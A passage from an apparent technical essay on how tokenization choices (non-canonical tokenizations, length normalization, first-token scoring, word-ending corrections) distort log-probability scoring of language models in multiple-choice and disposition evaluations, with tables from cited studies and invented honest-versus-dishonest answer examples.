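Most of the gap seems to come from a few words. Chirkova and colleagues sorted the words of their Wikipedia sample by the probability that their procedure, using GPT-2, would draw the canonical tokenization:

| Probability of the canonical tokenization | Share of words | Examples |
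|---|---|---|
| above 0.999 | 90% | the, larger, amphibians |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 6.1% | crocodiles, whenever |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.2% | warships, Tomasz |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7% | ironclad, Urabi |
| below 0.5 | 0.7% | temnospondyls, semiaquatic |

A common word is usually one or two tokens long, and that tokenization appears many times in the training data. A rare word takes more tokens and appears too seldom for the model to learn which tokenization the tokenizer uses. On Twitter data, the procedure drew a non-canonical tokenization for 2.2% of frequent words and 7.5% of rare ones.

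Geh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three other models, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M. Their estimates usually settled close to the canonical probability and were never meaningfully above it. The estimates that differed most came from samples that missed the canonical sequence, like the five unlucky draws for "cab". Geh and colleagues also searched for the most likely tokenization of an English sentence as they added words to it, and the search always returned the canonical one.

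But they found exceptions in text that the models had generated. Gemma's canonical tokenization of " tongueless" has three tokens and 47% of the string's probability, while " tongue" followed by "less" has 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence Hyp·nop·atu·rist has 0.04% of the probability and Hyp·no·patu·rist has 99.5%, so the canonical score is about 7.8 nats too low. These examples overstate how common the problem is, because a model is most likely to generate a non-canonical sequence where it gives one a high probability. Most of the non-canonical sequences the researchers found were code or non-English text.

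### A much larger gap

Vieira and colleagues' measurements point the other way. They compared the canonical score with beam summing on four newer models. The figures are in bits per byte, which in English is nearly the same as bits per character:

| Model | Canonical score | Beam summing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 18% |
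| Phi-4 14B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 17% |

As a share of the score, these gaps are at least eight times the largest one that Chirkova and colleagues found. Vieira and colleagues say the gaps arise because the models give some probability to non-canonical sequences and because the most likely tokenization of the text is often non-canonical.

The second reason doesn't contradict the other studies. The most likely tokenization of a long text is non-canonical if even one word has a non-canonical tokenization that is more likely than its canonical one. In the Wikipedia sample, the canonical tokenization had a probability below one half for 0.7% of words, which would be about five words in a text of 4,000 bytes. Geh and colleagues' search, by contrast, covered one short sentence of common words.

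The size of the gap is harder to reconcile. Importance sampling tends to underestimate the sum, so Chirkova and colleagues may have missed some probability. They probably didn't miss nearly this much, because they also enumerated every tokenization of seven short sentences and their estimates were mostly close to the exact values. The models differ too, and newer tokenizers may allow more alternative tokenizations. Vieira and colleagues used only the first 4,000 bytes of their corpus, so their result is weaker evidence for a general conclusion. Two beams recovered the whole improvement, so it came from a few alternatives rather than many unlikely ones. This would fit a passage that repeats the same unusual word or piece of formatting, although the paper doesn't break the gap down by word.

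The comparison of ByteSampler with beam summing also suggests that the large gap isn't general. Both methods had the same average loss, even though ByteSampler counts only canonical sequences, and a gap of 0.12 bits (0.08 nats) per byte should have been visible. The smaller estimates are therefore more plausible for ordinary text, but an evaluator using a recent model has good reason to measure the gap directly.

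### Benchmarks scored with non-canonical sequences

Even if the other tokenizations hold little probability, they might rank the options differently. Geh and colleagues tested this on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using 1,000 questions from each. They scored the text of every option, first with the canonical sequence and then with an importance sampling estimate of the marginal probability. They chose the number of samples separately for each model and benchmark, using a different set of questions. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

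| Model | Benchmark | Canonical | Estimated sum | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | HellaSwag | 59.6 | 60.4 | 41 |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenbookQA | 30.8 | 33.1 | 7 |
| Gemma 2B | HellaSwag | 54.7 | 55.8 | 256 |
| Gemma 2B | SocialIQA | 48.7 | 48.9 | 140 |
| Mamba 130M | HellaSwag | 32.4 | 31.6 | 256 |
| Mamba 130M | OpenbookQA | 16.6 | 22.3 | 1 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations, but most of the gains are small, and a score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Mamba's gain is the largest but the least convincing, because Mamba started well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A method that only added noise would also have moved its score towards 25%.

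The gains appeared before the estimates had settled, and with enough samples they should shrink again, because the estimate approaches the canonical probability. So the improvement can't come from a more accurate marginal probability. With a single sample, the ratio P(T)/Q(T) equals the product, over the steps, of the total probability of all tokens that fit the remaining text, whether or not the tokenizer would have used them. This score may contain useful information about the answer, but it isn't a good estimate of how likely the model is to write that answer.

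In a second test, the researchers separated the two kinds of sequences. They rescaled the canonical probabilities to add up to one across the options, did the same with the non-canonical ones, and combined them:

score = α × canonical share + (1 − α) × non-canonical share

When α was chosen on separate questions, accuracy again rose in eight of nine cases. For Llama 2 on OpenbookQA, it rose from 30.8% to 34.0% with α = 0.02, which puts almost all the weight on sequences whose total probability is very small.

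This shows that non-canonical sequences can carry information about the right answer. The method is of limited use for measuring a disposition, because the researchers chose α by checking which value gave more correct answers. A test of whether a model favours honesty has no answer key, so if different values of α indicated different dispositions, there would be no way to choose between them.

### From gaps to margins

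Each option's marginal log-probability is its canonical score plus its gap, so for two candidates c and d

marginal margin = canonical margin + gap(c) − gap(d)

If both options have the same gap, the margin doesn't change, however large the gap is. Only the difference matters.

GPT-2's gap of 0.005 bits per character on Wikipedia adds up to 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) over 100 characters. Its gap of about 0.03 bits per character on Twitter adds up to 3 bits (2.1 nats). Most of this cancels between two 100-character options that use similar words. If one option has 100 characters and the other has 60, a gap of 0.03 bits per character biases the canonical margin against the longer option by 1.2 bits (0.83 nats). In the clerk example, the options have 13 and 10 characters, so the same rate changes the 1.14-nat margin by only 0.06 nats.

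If the gap were 0.12 bits per byte, as in Vieira and colleagues' test, a 40-character difference in length between two candidates would shift their relative log-probability by about 3.3 nats, enough to reverse many comparisons.

These estimates extrapolate from averages over long texts to short completions, but the gap varies from word to word. A word from the largest group in the Wikipedia sample has a gap below about 0.001 nats, while a word whose canonical tokenization has half of the word's total probability has a gap of 0.69 nats. Most short options will therefore have almost no gap, and a few will have a large one.

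The short sentences that Chirkova and colleagues enumerated exactly allow a check. Multiplying their figures per character by the length of each sentence gives these gaps:

| Sentence | Gap in nats | Canonical share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| "runspiration from quotes" | 0.60 | 55% |
| "Did organgatuangs fly" | 0.35 | 70% |
| "the Buffalo-Pitt road" | 0.012 | 99% |
| "Television morning show" | 0.004 | over 99% |
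| "It's Friday today" | 0.0001 | over 99.9% |

An evaluator can safely use the canonical score when the options are made of common words, but should be more careful if one option contains an invented name, a misspelling or a rare technical term and the other doesn't. For example, a test might ask whether a model would recommend its developer's fictional product or a well-known competitor. The canonical score could understate the fictional product's log-probability by half a nat or more, because the model splits probability among several tokenizations of the name.

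### Which probability an evaluator should want

Researchers also disagree about whether the marginal probability is the right target. Cao and Rimell argue that it is, because it separates the language model's ability from the tokenizer's choices. Vieira and colleagues also say it is incorrect to judge a string's probability by its canonical token sequence alone, because models sometimes generate text using other sequences.

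A later paper with the same first author takes nearly the opposite position. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira and colleagues treat any probability on non-canonical sequences as a mistake, since these sequences never occur in the training data. They propose to remove it by conditioning the model on producing a canonical sequence:

corrected P(T) = P(T) / Z if T is canonical, and 0 otherwise

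Z is the total probability of all canonical sequences. The corrected model is provably at least as close to the true distribution of tokenized text as the original, and the improvement is −log Z.

Dividing by Z doesn't change a margin, because both options have the same divisor. For complete texts, the canonical margin therefore equals the corrected model's margin, and an evaluator who accepts this argument doesn't need to sum over tokenizations. The equality is only approximate for a completion that could continue, because the text may be more likely to stay canonical after one option than after the other.

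Whether to use the marginal probability or the canonical score depends on what the evaluator means by a disposition. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model would write a dishonest answer should use the marginal probability, because a reader sees the text and not the tokens. The canonical score is defensible for measuring what the model learned about the two answers, because it uses only the kind of sequence the model saw in training. For options made of common words, both scores will usually give nearly the same margin between the answers.

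### Models trained on varied tokenizations

The sum matters more if the developers varied the tokenization during training. One method, BPE dropout, randomly skips some merges each time it encodes a text. The tiny tokenizer that learned "he", "the" and "hen" normally encodes "then" as the·n. If it skips the merge of "t" and "he", the later merge of "he" and "n" applies, producing t·hen. BPE dropout is meant to make models less sensitive to how a word is split, and Cao and Rimell suggest sampling tokenizations in training for a similar reason.

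Geh and colleagues expect such models to give more probability to non-canonical sequences. Suppose, for illustration, that each word in the training data is tokenized canonically 60% of the time. A model that learned this perfectly would give the canonical sequence 60% of each word's probability, so the canonical sequence's log-probability would be 0.51 nats below the word's total. If one option were two words longer than the other, comparing only canonical sequences would put it at a disadvantage of about 1 nat, even if every word were common.

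The argument that non-canonical probability is a mistake also fails for these models, because non-canonical sequences occur in their training data. The marginal probability is therefore the natural target, but it is harder to estimate. Vieira and colleagues expect beam summing to need many more beams, because no small group of sequences would hold most of the probability. They think sampling might be the better choice.

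## Options that differ in number of tokens

The margin between two options can depend on how many tokens each one has, even if the evaluator has placed every space correctly, avoided a broken token at the end of the prompt and allowed for non-canonical tokenizations.

### Why a sum favours short options

The sum of log-probabilities favours short options because an added token can never raise it. For example, " I deleted it yesterday" can never score higher than " I deleted it", whatever the question, because the longer text begins with the shorter one.

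The effect can be larger than most of the distortions described so far. In the test of beam summing, Llama 3.1 8B had an average loss of 0.66 bits, or 0.46 nats, per byte of Wikipedia text. At that rate, 20 extra letters lower an option's log probability by about 9 nats, which makes it roughly 9,000 times less probable.

The sum of an option's token log-probabilities correctly reflects that a model is usually less likely to write a particular long sentence than a particular short one. But it misleads evaluators who read it as a preference between the options' meanings. A curt denial and a detailed confession, for example, differ in both honesty and length, and the sum reflects both differences.

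### Tokens and letters

A word's token count doesn't depend only on its length. Gemma's tokenizer splits the invented 13-letter word "Hypnopaturist" into four tokens, while a common word of the same length, such as "international", is usually a single token. Adding one letter can also double the count. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two.

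An answer with more characters can have fewer tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of graduate-level mathematics questions, gives "(0,0)" and "no stationary points" as an example of a short answer and a long one. A tokenizer that treats each digit, comma and bracket as a token needs five tokens for the first answer but probably only three for the second, which has four times as many characters.

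In theory, the number of tokens shouldn't affect a text's probability. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes different tokenizations as different ways of dividing the same total among the steps of the chain rule. The study also checked whether the sentences its models preferred had fewer tokens, and found significant differences in token count for some models but no systematic pattern.

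*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models reliably assign a string a lower log-probability when the tokenizer represents it as two tokens instead of one, although in theory the split should not matter. A rare word may therefore score low partly because it is rare and partly because the tokenizer splits it.

### Formulas that correct for length

Let x be the prompt and y an option with m tokens and b bytes. The sum is

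S(y) = log P(y | x)

Evaluators use three main corrections:

mean per token = S(y) / m

mean per byte = S(y) / b

neutral-prompt score = S(y) − log P(y | x₀)

Some evaluators divide by characters instead of bytes. The two counts are equal in plain English text, but "é" takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. In the last formula, x₀ is a neutral prompt that leaves out the question, so the score, also known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

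These rules can disagree about the same two options. Suppose, with invented scores, that the prompt is "Asked who had deleted the file, the clerk said:". The honest option, " I deleted it", scores −6.0 nats over three tokens and 13 bytes, and the dishonest one, " Somebody else", scores −5.0 nats over two tokens and 14 bytes. After the neutral prompt "The clerk said:", they score −9.0 and −7.0 nats.

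| Rule | Honest | Dishonest | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6.0 | −5.0 | dishonest |
| Mean per token | −2.00 | −2.50 | honest |
| Mean per token, if "Somebody" is two tokens | −2.00 | −1.67 | dishonest |
| Mean per byte | −0.46 | −0.36 | dishonest |
| Neutral-prompt score | 3.0 | 2.0 | honest |

The third row shows a hypothetical second model that gives both texts the same probabilities as the first but has a tokenizer that splits "Somebody" into " Some" and "body". Despite this, the mean per token makes one model look honest and the other dishonest. The mean per byte is the same for both models, because the text has 14 bytes however it is split. EleutherAI gives this as the reason its evaluation library reports the mean per byte and not the mean per token. Even with bytes as the divisor, a broken token at the end of the prompt would still distort the sum being divided.

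The corrections also change what a margin means. A difference of 1.0 nat between sums means that one option is 2.7 times as probable as the other, but a difference of 0.50 between per-token averages can't be read this way. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that corrected scores no longer correspond to the model's true probabilities. They add that the neutral-prompt score can give a "probability" above one, as with the honest option, whose score of 3.0 would be a probability of 20.

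### The mean per token favours predictable endings

Once a model has read the first part of a word, the rest is often nearly certain. The later tokens then add almost nothing to the summed log-probability but still increase the divisor in the per-token mean. Suppose that after "The athletes", a model gives " admire" a log-probability of −6.0 and gives the two tokens of " admires" −8.0 and −0.2. The sum is higher for the correct form, " admire" (−6.0 against −8.2), but the mean per token is higher for " admires" (−4.1 against −6.0).

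Michaelov and Arnett observed this in base models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. They compared singular and plural verbs after singular and plural subjects. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular form always had the higher mean, even after a plural subject. With the sum, the models at first preferred the one-token plural form and later improved for all types of sentence. Length may not be the main reason for that early preference, because the plural is also more common ("admire" appears 868,285 times in the training corpus and "admires" 97,112 times) and the models initially preferred it even for verbs whose singular and plural forms are both one token.

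*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern in whole responses. Tokens near the end had higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning, so longer responses tended to have higher average log-probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens can therefore replace a bias towards short options with a bias towards long ones.

The rule is still in use, including in some tests for misalignment. Raimondi and colleagues give its formula for their benchmark, but say they ran the benchmark with EleutherAI's library, which corrects for length by dividing by the number of bytes. Unless they changed the library, their published figures are probably based on means per byte.

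### The mean per byte distorts short answers

Dividing log-probabilities by byte length can create a length effect where there was none. Suppose " No" has a probability of 0.50 and " Yes" has 0.45, and each is one token. Their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.80, so " No" scores higher. Dividing by three bytes and four bytes gives −0.23 and −0.20, so " Yes" scores higher, only because it has one more letter.

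This may have happened in one of the tasks that Gu and colleagues used to compare the rules. The sum and the mean per token gave identical accuracy for every model listed, as they would if all options had the same number of tokens. Dividing by characters still changed accuracy, from 56.6% to 61.1% for Pythia-1B and from 91.2% to 90.4% for Llama 3 70B. An evaluator with one-token options such as " Yes" and " No" should therefore use the sum.

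### The neutral-prompt score answers a different question

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) introduced a version of the neutral-prompt score. Different wordings of the same answer, such as " I deleted it" and " I erased it", compete for probability, so a correct answer in an unusual wording can lose to a wrong answer in a common one, even when the options have the same length. Subtracting each option's score after a neutral prompt removes the advantage of common wordings. The paper's neutral prompt is a short text that fits the task, usually just the end of the real prompt.

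The result depends on which neutral prompt the evaluator chooses. Biderman and colleagues list an empty text, a token that marks the start of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) describes a test that asked models to choose from a menu of phrases. The first neutral prompt left out the menu, which turned out to be wrong because a model's general preference among the phrases exists only when the menu is there, and varies with the number of phrases on it. The final version kept the menu and removed everything specific to the question.

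When an evaluator is measuring a disposition, the subtraction may remove part of it. If a model answers " Somebody else" to almost any question about blame, that habit raises the score after both prompts, so it largely cancels. The neutral-prompt score shows whether this question makes the denial more likely than usual, while the sum measures how likely the denial is.

### No correction is best for every task

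In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, the neutral-prompt score was best for Falcon-7B on one task (49.7%, against 41.6% for the sum) and worst on another (69.8%, against 77.0%). *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that the mean per character often outperformed the mean per token on the HellaSwag and PIQA benchmarks, but not always.

Researchers therefore often use different rules for different benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the mean per character for the easier questions in a collection of grade-school science questions and the neutral-prompt score for the harder ones. EleutherAI notes that the GPT-3 evaluations also used a neutral-prompt score for only a few tasks, with no justification except that it improved performance. Researchers can choose a rule by performance only when the questions have correct answers, which the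 questions in a test of dispositions don't have.

Qian and colleagues instead looked for scoring methods that separated models from chance, gave scores that improved steadily with training and ranked models consistently. They tested 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each. Among pairs of set-ups that differed only in the correction, the mean per character won just 55% of the time. The neutral-prompt score won 66% of the time on separation from chance but only 18% on steady improvement. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%.

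### Scoring only the first token

Another way to avoid the length problem is to compare only the first token of each option. This also takes little compute, because a single run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible first tokens. It works if each option is a single token, but it can fail in two ways when options are longer.

The options may share a first token. In the earlier clerk example, " I deleted it" and " I kept it" both begin with " I", so the first-token margin is zero, while the full margin is 1.14 nats. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues could not use the first token to compare numbers in Phi-3.

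The first token may also begin many other continuations. In the example with " Somebody else", suppose " I" has a probability of 0.30 and " Somebody" has 0.01. The first-token margin then favours the honest option by 3.4 nats, although the summed log-probability favours the dishonest one by 1.0. Most of the probability of " I" may belong to answers that are not confessions, like " I don't know" or " I never touched it".

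Letter labels have the same problem when the model's reply doesn't begin with the letter it chooses. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which begins with the label "A" although the answer is C. A reply such as "I believe the answer is A" begins with a token that isn't a label. Output prefilling, which is writing the beginning of the reply for the model, makes a label more likely to come next.

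The size of the error varies between models. *Look at the Text* (2024) measured accuracy on MMLU using the first token and using the written answer, with these results in percent:

| Model | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

*My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token scores badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, and warned that this is a particular concern when a sensitive question is likely to lead to a refusal. These models are older, and all had been trained to chat. A base model given "Answer:" is less likely to start with a polite preamble, so the figures probably overstate the problem for base models with labels. The figures also don't cover shared first tokens, which cause the same failure in any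 model.

### How often the rule changes the choice

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of getting an answer from four models, including Llama 2 7B and two OpenAI models. The questions tested whether a model could interpret irony, metaphor, deceit and similar uses of language. The methods included the sum, length-corrected and neutral-prompt scores, label scoring and free generation.

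Scoring the labels worked best for three of the four models, while free generation was slightly better for the fourth. For one of the OpenAI models, the best method also changed with the type of question. The choice of method seemed to matter more for models that performed worse overall. The researchers judged this from charts, and they don't report how often two methods gave different answers to the same question.

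Huynh reports this in a test based on a board game, in which a player knows a hidden pair of objects and hints at it by choosing one phrase from a fixed menu. The seven models tested were four instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, two Qwen3 base models and an instruction-tuned OLMo 2. The phrases differed in length, and on one menu "moves" was one token and "stays still" was three. Huynh scored every choice by the sum, the mean per token and the neutral-prompt score.

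Huynh reports that the rules picked the same phrase in only 58.0% and 63.4% of cases. The three rules form three pairs, and the paper doesn't explain which pairs these two figures describe. They most likely compare the neutral-prompt score, which was the main rule, with each of the other two. If so, switching from the main rule to one of the others changed the chosen phrase in roughly 37% or 42% of cases.

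The rule also affected what Huynh could conclude about some models. The table shows how well the chosen phrases singled out the hidden pair, on a scale where the best possible phrase scores 1 and a random choice averages 0.459:

| Model | Neutral-prompt score | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (instruction-tuned) | 0.498 | 0.555 | 0.543 |
| OLMo 2 7B (instruction-tuned) | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.601 |
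| Qwen3 8B (base) | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.493 |

OLMo 2 and the smallest Qwen3 were significantly better than random under the sum and the mean per token, but not under the neutral-prompt score. The base model was indistinguishable from random under all three. Most of the models did poorly on this task, and when a model has only a weak preference, the scoring rule can more easily change which option scores higher. The rules should agree more often when one option is much more probable than the other.

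### Writing options of equal length

An evaluator who writes the options can make them equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify properties of the hardware and number formats they run on, uses options such as "16-bit" that all have the same format and number of tokens. When token counts are equal, scoring by the sum or by the mean per token always selects the same option. The evaluator must check the counts again for every tokenizer. Options of equal length can also differ in familiarity, so a model may still prefer "16-bit" because it is a common phrase.

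Labels also have equal lengths, but they only help if the model can use them. Huynh tried letter labels, and the choices didn't depend on the question in any of the 32 combinations of model, menu and label style. In 11 of them, the model chose the same letter every time. When neither equal-length wording nor labels will work, Huynh's procedure is a reasonable alternative. Huynh fixed the main rule before running any model, computed the others in the same run, and, if a finding held under only one rule, said so in the same sentence as the finding.

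## Where a completion ends

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the clerk deleted the file, then scores the option " Yes" by its probability. That score includes the probability of " Yes, but only by accident" and of every other answer that starts with the same token. The evaluator may instead want the probability that the model answers "Yes" and nothing more.

### Two probabilities for one answer

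The prefix probability of an answer is the probability that the continuation begins with the answer's characters. The whole-answer probability is the probability that the continuation is that answer and then ends. For a complete text S, Vieira and colleagues connect the two with a single factor:

P(text is exactly S) = P(text begins with S) × P(end of sequence | S)

The last factor is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which the model predicts along with all its other tokens.

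Requiring the document to end is often too strict for a short answer. In the whole documents a base model was trained on, an exam answer is usually followed by a line break and another question, so the model may assign a high probability to the answer ending but a low one to the document ending. The evaluator has to choose what counts as an ending. In an invented example, the model gives " Yes" a probability of 0.40 and " No" 0.20 after "Did the clerk delete the file? Answer:".

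| Required ending | Its probability after " Yes" | Its probability after " No" | " Yes" with ending | " No" with ending | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual score) | | | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.69 |
| Line break | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.00 |
| Full stop | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.29 |
| End-of-sequence token | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.00 |
| Any of these three | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.204 | 0.184 | 0.10 |

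The margin shrinks because this model often continues " Yes" with a comma and a qualification, and rarely does so after " No". If a qualified yes still counts as a confession, the evaluator should use the usual score. If only a plain yes counts, the model is almost undecided. For two candidates c and d, the general rule is

whole-answer margin = usual margin + log P(ending | c) − log P(ending | d)

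Computing the two extra terms doesn't require running the model again. EleutherAI's library drops the option's last token from the input, but an evaluator who keeps it gets the probabilities of all possible endings from the same run.

### Longer words inside and outside the score

The usual score is the probability that the model writes exactly the option's tokens, followed by anything. It can be lower than the option's prefix probability because it leaves out continuations in which one longer token covers the option's last characters.

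A completion's score can be far lower than its prefix probability. *Are you going to finish that?* reports that, after " natural language", Llama 3.2 gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 but " processin" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. Every text that begins with " processing" also begins with " processin", so the prefix probability of " processin" must be at least 0.788. Its score is about 58,000 times lower, a difference of 11 nats, because it is the probability of the tokens " process" and "in", which the model almost never uses to write " processing".

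Adding up the probabilities of every tokenization of " processin" doesn't help, because the sum leaves out the token " processing", which spells a different string. The covering includes that token. The score is also higher than the probability of writing " process" and "in" and then stopping, because it includes everything that could follow "in".

Ordinary answer options can also be the beginning of longer words, as " Yes" is of " Yesterday". If the tokenizer has a single token for " Yesterday", the score of " Yes" excludes the probability of " Yesterday", which is usually what the evaluator wants. But GPT-2's tokenizer splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the score of " mat" includes the probability of " matron". Whether a word's score includes the probability of a longer word therefore depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

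### Why word probabilities can sum to more than one

Most tokenizers attach a space to the start of the next word, so no token marks the end of a word. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) prove that word probabilities can therefore sum to more than one, where a word is one token that begins with a space, followed by any number of tokens that don't.

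The probabilities of candidate completions can sum to more than 1. Suppose a model always writes " mat" at some point in a text and then always writes "ron". The word "mat" has a probability of 1, and "matron" has a probability of 1 × 1 = 1. These sum to 2, although the model only ever writes "matron".

Real models have a milder version of this problem. Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France" in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The first sentence makes more sense, but "matron" can't score higher than "mat", because its probability is that of " mat" multiplied by that of "ron" given " mat". The oddness of "mat" instead lowers the probability of " in", because "ron" takes some of the probability available for the next token. In running text, this moves part of the penalty from one word to the next. If a candidate completion ends with "mat", its score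 leaves out that part of the penalty, because the next word isn't scored.

Oh and Schuler's remedy, whitespace-trailing decoding, counts the space after a word as part of the word and the space before it as part of the previous word:

corrected P(word) = P(word) × P(space next | context + word) / P(space next | context)

P(space next) is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. The corrected probabilities sum to one because each continuation now counts towards only one word, the one that ends at the next space.

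Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived nearly the same formula, but theirs also counts the end-of-sequence token as the end of a word. In their example, the word "mark" follows "She saw the", and the vocabulary has ten tokens, including "er" and "tion". Without the correction, the score of "mark" includes the probabilities of "marker" and even "marktion".

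They also show that the correction is unnecessary for tokenizers that mark the ends of words, like the 2015 version of byte-pair encoding. However, several tokenizers of this kind omit the mark at the end of a text or before punctuation, where short answers usually end, so they need a different correction there.

The formula simplifies for a candidate completion of several words. When the evaluator multiplies the corrected probabilities, the space factors between words cancel. Only the factors before the first word and after the last word remain, and the one before the first word is the same for every option after a given prompt. The correction to a margin therefore has the same form as the whole-answer rule, with a space as the required ending.

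### Tests on human reading

Both studies tested their corrections on human reading data. Psycholinguists use a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) to predict how long people take to read it.

Oh and Schuler first looked at garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In the invented example "When the clerk left the room turned quiet", readers tend to take "the room" as what the clerk left and have to revise this at "turned". A comma after "left" prevents the confusion. GPT-2 gives a comma after "room" a high probability, so it gives the space before "turned" a low one. The correction moves this penalty from "turned" to "room".

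The researchers tested several sizes of GPT-2 on 24 such sentences, which 2,000 people had read. The correction reduced the predicted slowdown on the two words after "turned", and the reduction was significant in all but one comparison. Language models were already known to predict too small a slowdown in these sentences, so the correction made their predictions worse.

They then tested Pythia models of different sizes and stages of training on two sets of ordinary reading times, Natural Stories and Dundee. The corrected surprisals fitted the data less well, especially for models trained on about 256 to 1,000 batches.

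Pimentel and Meister found the opposite on the same two datasets and on two others, Brown and Provo. They tested 11 fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured how much surprisal improved a statistical model of reading times. The correction increased this improvement in all 44 combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 8% on Provo and by less than 2% on the others. The increase was significant in only three of the 44 combinations, but it was significant for each dataset when they pooled the models. In a separate test, the correction weakened the relationship between surprisal and word length. The correction changed none of the earlier conclusions they rechecked.

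Oh and Schuler suggest that the two studies disagree because their statistical models differ in which other predictors they include. The disagreement also doesn't settle which formula is correct, because a mathematically consistent word probability isn't necessarily a better predictor of reading time.

Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, argue that whether to include the space after a word is an empirical question. Eye-tracking researchers traditionally group a word with the space before it. Giulianelli and colleagues propose converting the token-level model into a character-level one and using whichever piece of text has the surprisal that best predicts reading behavior. In one dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was a better predictor of whether readers would skip the word than the surprisal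 of the whole word.

These results are weak evidence about candidate answers, and Oh and Schuler say that their work doesn't cover question answering. However, they expect the correction to matter most in models with little training and next to improbable spaces, such as at the end of a clause, where the model predicts punctuation. An answer usually ends where a clause ends, so a correction that barely matters in running text could matter more there.

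### Choosing what counts as an ending

A space is a poor way to mark the end of an answer, because the model will often write a full stop or a line break instead. Pimentel and Meister leave the choice of what ends a word to the researcher. If words end only at spaces, "word's" is one word. If punctuation also ends a word, the sum in the correction must include the tokens that begin with punctuation.

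Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that no fixed list of tokens can correctly mark where a word ends. A comma ends a word in "end, he said" but not in "1,000", and an apostrophe has different roles in "don't" and "cat's". An evaluator who offers the option " 1" has the same problem, because a comma after it could end the answer or continue a larger number.

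They also point out that both corrections treat a word at the start of a text as a different unit from the same word after a space. Similarly, "Yes" at the start of a chat reply and " Yes" after a colon are the same answer but have different tokens. Kiegeland and colleagues propose choosing the units first and then adding up the probabilities of all texts that correspond to each one. For a test of dispositions, this would mean deciding in advance which texts count as a yes, such as "Yes" followed by a full stop or a line break, and summing their probabilities.

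### One option that begins another

A tokenizer's vocabulary can change which of two options, such as " not" and " nothing", gets the higher probability. Suppose a model would write the complete word "nothing" with probability 0.30 and the complete word "not" with probability 0.10. One tokenizer has a token for each word, while another splits " nothing" into " not" and "hing".

| Score | " not" | " nothing" | Preferred option |
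|---|---|---|---|
| One token each | 0.10 | 0.30 | " nothing" |
| " nothing" split in two | 0.40 | 0.30 | " not" |
| " nothing" split in two, corrected | 0.10 | 0.30 | " nothing" |

When the tokenizer splits " nothing" into " not" and "hing", the token " not" has a probability of 0.40, and "hing" follows it 75% of the time. The correction multiplies 0.40 by the remaining 25%, which gives 0.10. A method that adds up the covering gives " not" 0.40 with either tokenizer, because it computes the prefix probability, which also includes text that continues as " nothing".

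*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to answers that name a location, so that a word's score excludes longer words that begin with it. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, compares the word a model chose with an alternative. In a few examples, the alternative had a higher product of token probabilities than the chosen word. Word endings may not be the only cause, because the model's search procedure compares whole sequences and can choose a word that isn't the most probable at its position.

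### The label " A"

The label " A" is also an English article, and correcting for word endings doesn't separate the two, because both are complete words. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives " A" a probability of 0.30 and " B" a probability of 0.20. If the probability that a line break or full stop comes next is 0.40 after " A" and 0.90 after " B", the probabilities of the labels followed by an ending are 0.12 and 0.18. Including the ending changes a 0.41-nat margin for " A" into an equal margin for " B".

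A character-level prefix probability makes this worse because it also counts completions that start with " An", " All" or " After". The ending should match the prompt's format. If the prompt lists the options as "A. basalt" and "B. iron", the model may repeat the letter and the text, so a full stop and a line break should both count as endings.

### Final punctuation

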